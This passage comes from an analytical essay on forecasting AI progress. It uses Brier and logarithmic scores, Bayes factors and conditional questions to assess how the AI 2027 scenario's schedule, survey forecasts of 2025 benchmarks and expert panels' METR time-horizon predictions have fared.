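| Brier score if a model had reached 85% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic score if a model had reached 85% | 0.51 | 1.20 |

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score if she states what she believes. If an event has probability q and she says p, her expected Brier score is

$$2q(1-q)+2(p-q)^2$$

Her answer affects only the second term, which is zero if p equals q. If 30% was the right probability in August, the revision lowered her expected score from 0.60 to 0.42. But the revision still had a 30% chance of making her actual score worse, so a single result is weak evidence about whether a revision was wise.

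The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. Here the outcome favours the August forecast over the January one by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. A forecaster's published probabilities for near-term results are therefore likelihoods, but they are conditional on her whole view of AI rather than on each possible arrival date.

Scoring forecasts of the arrival date year by year doesn't help much. If no Automated Coder (AC) arrives in 2027, a forecaster who gave arrival that year a 5% chance is favored over one who gave it 10% by a Bayes factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06.

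### How closely AI followed the scenario

*AI 2027* describes one sequence of events without probabilities, so neither rule can score it. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo instead compared its schedule with what happened, using only results up to the end of 2025. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace of 1 if the quantity changed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it changed half as fast.

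| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Treating the 15 predictions separately gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computation, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figures because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computation. That reason is fair, but it makes the result depend on a judgement about which predictions matter.

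The score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation where coding automation arrives on the scenario's schedule. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph that the group originally shared, but that graph contained an error.

The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research. Lifland explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this score was mostly due to a revised view of the level of uplift, not of its growth. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and Lifland's group lowered its estimate for early 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that the group had put uplift at 1.2 in April 2025 and expected 1.5 by December, but now thinks the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Uplift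 then grew by 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 (17%) if measured from the original April estimate, but by 0.2 (67%) if measured from the revised one.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Some of the change came from dropping predictions whose dates had passed. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench miss had been large, but also predictions about computation that had mostly been on schedule, so the net effect is unclear. The group's worst error by then was about public attention to AI, which it had expected to grow much faster. That metric arguably doesn't belong in a pace used to estimate when an AC will arrive, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

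### From a pace to a date

The group turned the pace into a date by stretching the schedule. The scenario came out in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the calculation puts the scenario's AC at the start of 2027. At a pace of r, the real date is

$$2025.25+\frac{2027-2025.25}{r}$$

| Pace | AC, if the scenario has it at the start of 2027 | AC, if the scenario has it in mid-March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 |
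| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The first column of dates roughly matches the group's published figures, which are mid-2027 for a pace of 75% and early 2028 for 60%. In April, however, the group wrote that a pace of 65% would mean an AC in 2028, while this formula gives December 2027. The starting date could explain the difference. In its February grading, the group used simulated futures in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, and starting the formula from that date does put an AC in 2028. A superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger system than an AC, so a slightly earlier starting date for the AC is defensible, but the choice of date moves the answer by about three months.

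The choice of average matters more. The same data give February averages from 58% to 84%. An AC arrives in April 2028 at the lowest average and eleven months earlier, in May 2027, at the highest.

The formula also assumes that AI will keep falling behind schedule at the same rate. At a pace of 75%, AI was about four months behind schedule by mid-August 2026. If the delay stays at four months, an AC arrives in May 2027 instead of August. On the other hand, the group expects growth in computation and staff to slow. In February it used its simulation model to adjust for this, which moved the scenario's takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August calculation leaves out that adjustment.

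Stretching a schedule is an update without a likelihood, though it may look like a measurement. The group didn't estimate how probable a pace of 75% would be if an AC were due in 2035. That pace might still be quite probable, because revenue and time horizons could follow the scenario for two years before coding stalls on something neither measures. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to an AC by the end of 2028, and thinks a pace of 70–90% was 50% likely if an AC arrives by then and 30% likely if it doesn't. Seeing that pace should move her to 53%. A reader who adopts August 2027 assumes that the order of events was certain and only the pace was in doubt.

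In February, the forecasters' own medians for full coding automation were well after the stretched date, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. In August, Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast earlier by one month because of the pace. He also noted that the stretched date agreed with his three other methods. That agreement adds little evidence, because the pace is partly an average of time horizons, uplift and revenue, which are also the inputs to those methods.

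### Forecasts of AI in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Many respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

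| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
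| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average the intervals contained the result 77% of the time, close to the intended 80%, but this is based on only seven outcomes. The largest error was in revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that even if forecasters had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue tripled each year, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

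Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its models' official risk levels. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier scores were 0.32, 0.98 and 0.245, averaging 0.515. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.5.

FrontierMath offers a rare chance to check a revised forecast against the result. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Respondents moved about a third further than they should have, but ended up much closer. They overshot partly because the 25% was OpenAI's own measurement, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was only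 18.7%.

People who expected advanced AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. If progress had been clearly fast or slow, one group should have forecast more accurately. On a leaderboard where forecasting scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher being better, the mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014 for those who expected it by 2030 and 0.059 for those who expected it later. Two equally skilled groups would differ by at least that much 39% of the time, so the 2025 results gave little reason to trust one group's arrival dates over the other's.

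### Why a benchmark miss need not move a timeline

Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but think it means little. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about how far away advanced AI is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2035. If she thinks a SWE-bench score below 85% was 40% likely if AGI arrives by then and 50% likely if it doesn't, seeing such a score lowers her forecast to 44%. If she thinks the score was equally likely either way, her forecast stays at 50%. Ignoring the low score would be a mistake only if she had treated a high one as good evidence for early arrival.

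A forecast can also miss because of flaws in the benchmark or in how scores are reported. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that flawed problems had held SWE-bench scores down, citing error rates of 5–10%. But a reader of the AI Futures Project post noted that in early 2026 OpenAI called the benchmark a poor measure of the best systems, because it had flawed tests and models had already seen the solutions. On Cybench, some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were partly about what companies would report, so the 20-point error doesn't show that they underestimated AI's abilities by that much.

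### Expert panels and the 80% horizon

Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have instead mostly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute had earlier found similar underestimates on three other benchmarks.

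A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous four leading models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck affects the score. A model that can solve 20% of such problems will solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, and if four such models take the test independently, there is an even chance that at least one will. The question counted only the best score, so forecasters should have allowed for a lucky one. The miss is still evidence that they expected too little progress, but weaker evidence than a jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

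In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months, which is the average METR has measured since 2019. With a doubling every four months, the rate Kokotajlo had adopted that April, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours.

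On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. This result exceeded the public's median and came within half an hour of the other medians, with more than seven months left. METR's June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was too unclear to add much.

The panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Reaching that level from Mythos Preview's would take about 1.4 more doublings, which at seven months each would put it in early 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown, and they may well revise it. How far they should then move their AGI date of 2050 depends on what they think remains to be done after eight-hour tasks, which we can't tell from these medians.

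### Writing the revision down first

A forecaster can prepare for such a result by stating beforehand what she would believe after each outcome, as Greenblatt has done. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot of this kind in August 2025. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, given several hypothetical test results.

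McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find useful forecasting questions by asking experts to build simple networks of near-term questions whose answers would change a long-term forecast. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions based on the study, it ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. The long-term question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, so it concerned extinction rather than AI arrival dates. Visitors to Metaculus can answer it outright, and again assuming that each of four informative indicators does or doesn't occur.

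The same method works for dates. Suppose a near-term question has a chance q of resolving yes, after which the forecaster would give the milestone a probability a, and otherwise b. The expected squared change in her forecast is

$$q(1-q)(a-b)^2$$

The following figures are invented.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | AC by 2030 if it happens | AC by 2030 if it doesn't | Expected squared change |
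|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long projects unaided | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.0336 |
| A benchmark score passes a set level | 50% | 45% | 39% | 0.0009 |
| An AI company dismisses half its engineers | 2% | 90% | 41% | 0.0047 |

Each row averages to 42%, as conservation of expected evidence requires if her forecast today is 42%. The month-long projects are about 37 times as informative as the benchmark. The dismissals would change her forecast most, but they are too unlikely to be worth waiting for.

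Conditional forecasts like these are hard to apply exactly. If AI completes the month-long projects but investment has collapsed, her 70% no longer applies. She can still use it as a starting point and explain any departure from it.

People who disagree may also need different questions. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would have updated on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment research. If forecasters with short and long timelines differ in the same way, one shared benchmark won't settle their dispute.

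### Small and frequent revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied which habits of revision are associated with accuracy, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. They measured how many distinct forecasts a person made on a question, how often she confirmed a forecast by re-entering it, and how large her changes were on average. For example, someone who enters 25%, re-enters 25%, then enters 45% and finally 9% has made three distinct forecasts and one confirmation. Her two changes, of 20 and 36 points, average 28 points.

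The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The less skilled tended to re-enter their old forecasts or make rare, large changes. Frequent revisers looked at more information and improved as a question went on, while those who revised in small steps seem to have been more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction.

Someone with a poor first forecast therefore can't fix it by updating slowly. Some experimental evidence suggests that the habits can be taught. Scientific American reports that the researchers gave a random half of the participants an hour of training, after which those people made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate. But the training may also have improved their accuracy in other ways.

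The tournament rewarded prompt revision because it averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. The forecaster in the SWE-bench example averages about 0.50 for the year if she moves from 60% to 30% at the start of August, and about 0.32 if she does so at the start of April.

These questions mostly resolved within months, and participants could learn from their scores. Timeline forecasters get no such feedback on the arrival date, so the habits may help them less. The evidence is most relevant to near-term forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, where forecasters can revise monthly and find out within a year whether the revisions helped.

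### When the tests run out

All these checks need a test that can still distinguish between systems. Once the best models score close to the maximum, another high score is nearly certain whether an AC is one year away or fifteen, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. Harder benchmarks can replace the old ones, but nobody will have made early forecasts of the scores on them. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem when it wanted to grade *AI 2027* on newer benchmarks, most of which didn't exist when it wrote the scenario.

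METR's tasks have a similar limit. In spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. At that ratio, a system with an eight-hour 80% horizon would have a 50% horizon of about 64 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The panel's question about eight-hour tasks may therefore have no clear answer unless METR builds longer tasks.

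The next test of *AI 2027* has the same problem. If events follow the scenario's schedule, the group's older model implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while its newer one implies about a year. Those figures differ by roughly four doublings, and METR can't currently measure either, so the group will have to rely more on uplift and revenue. Approximate revenue figures for AI companies are public, but a revised estimate of the starting level of uplift was enough to produce a score of 17%.
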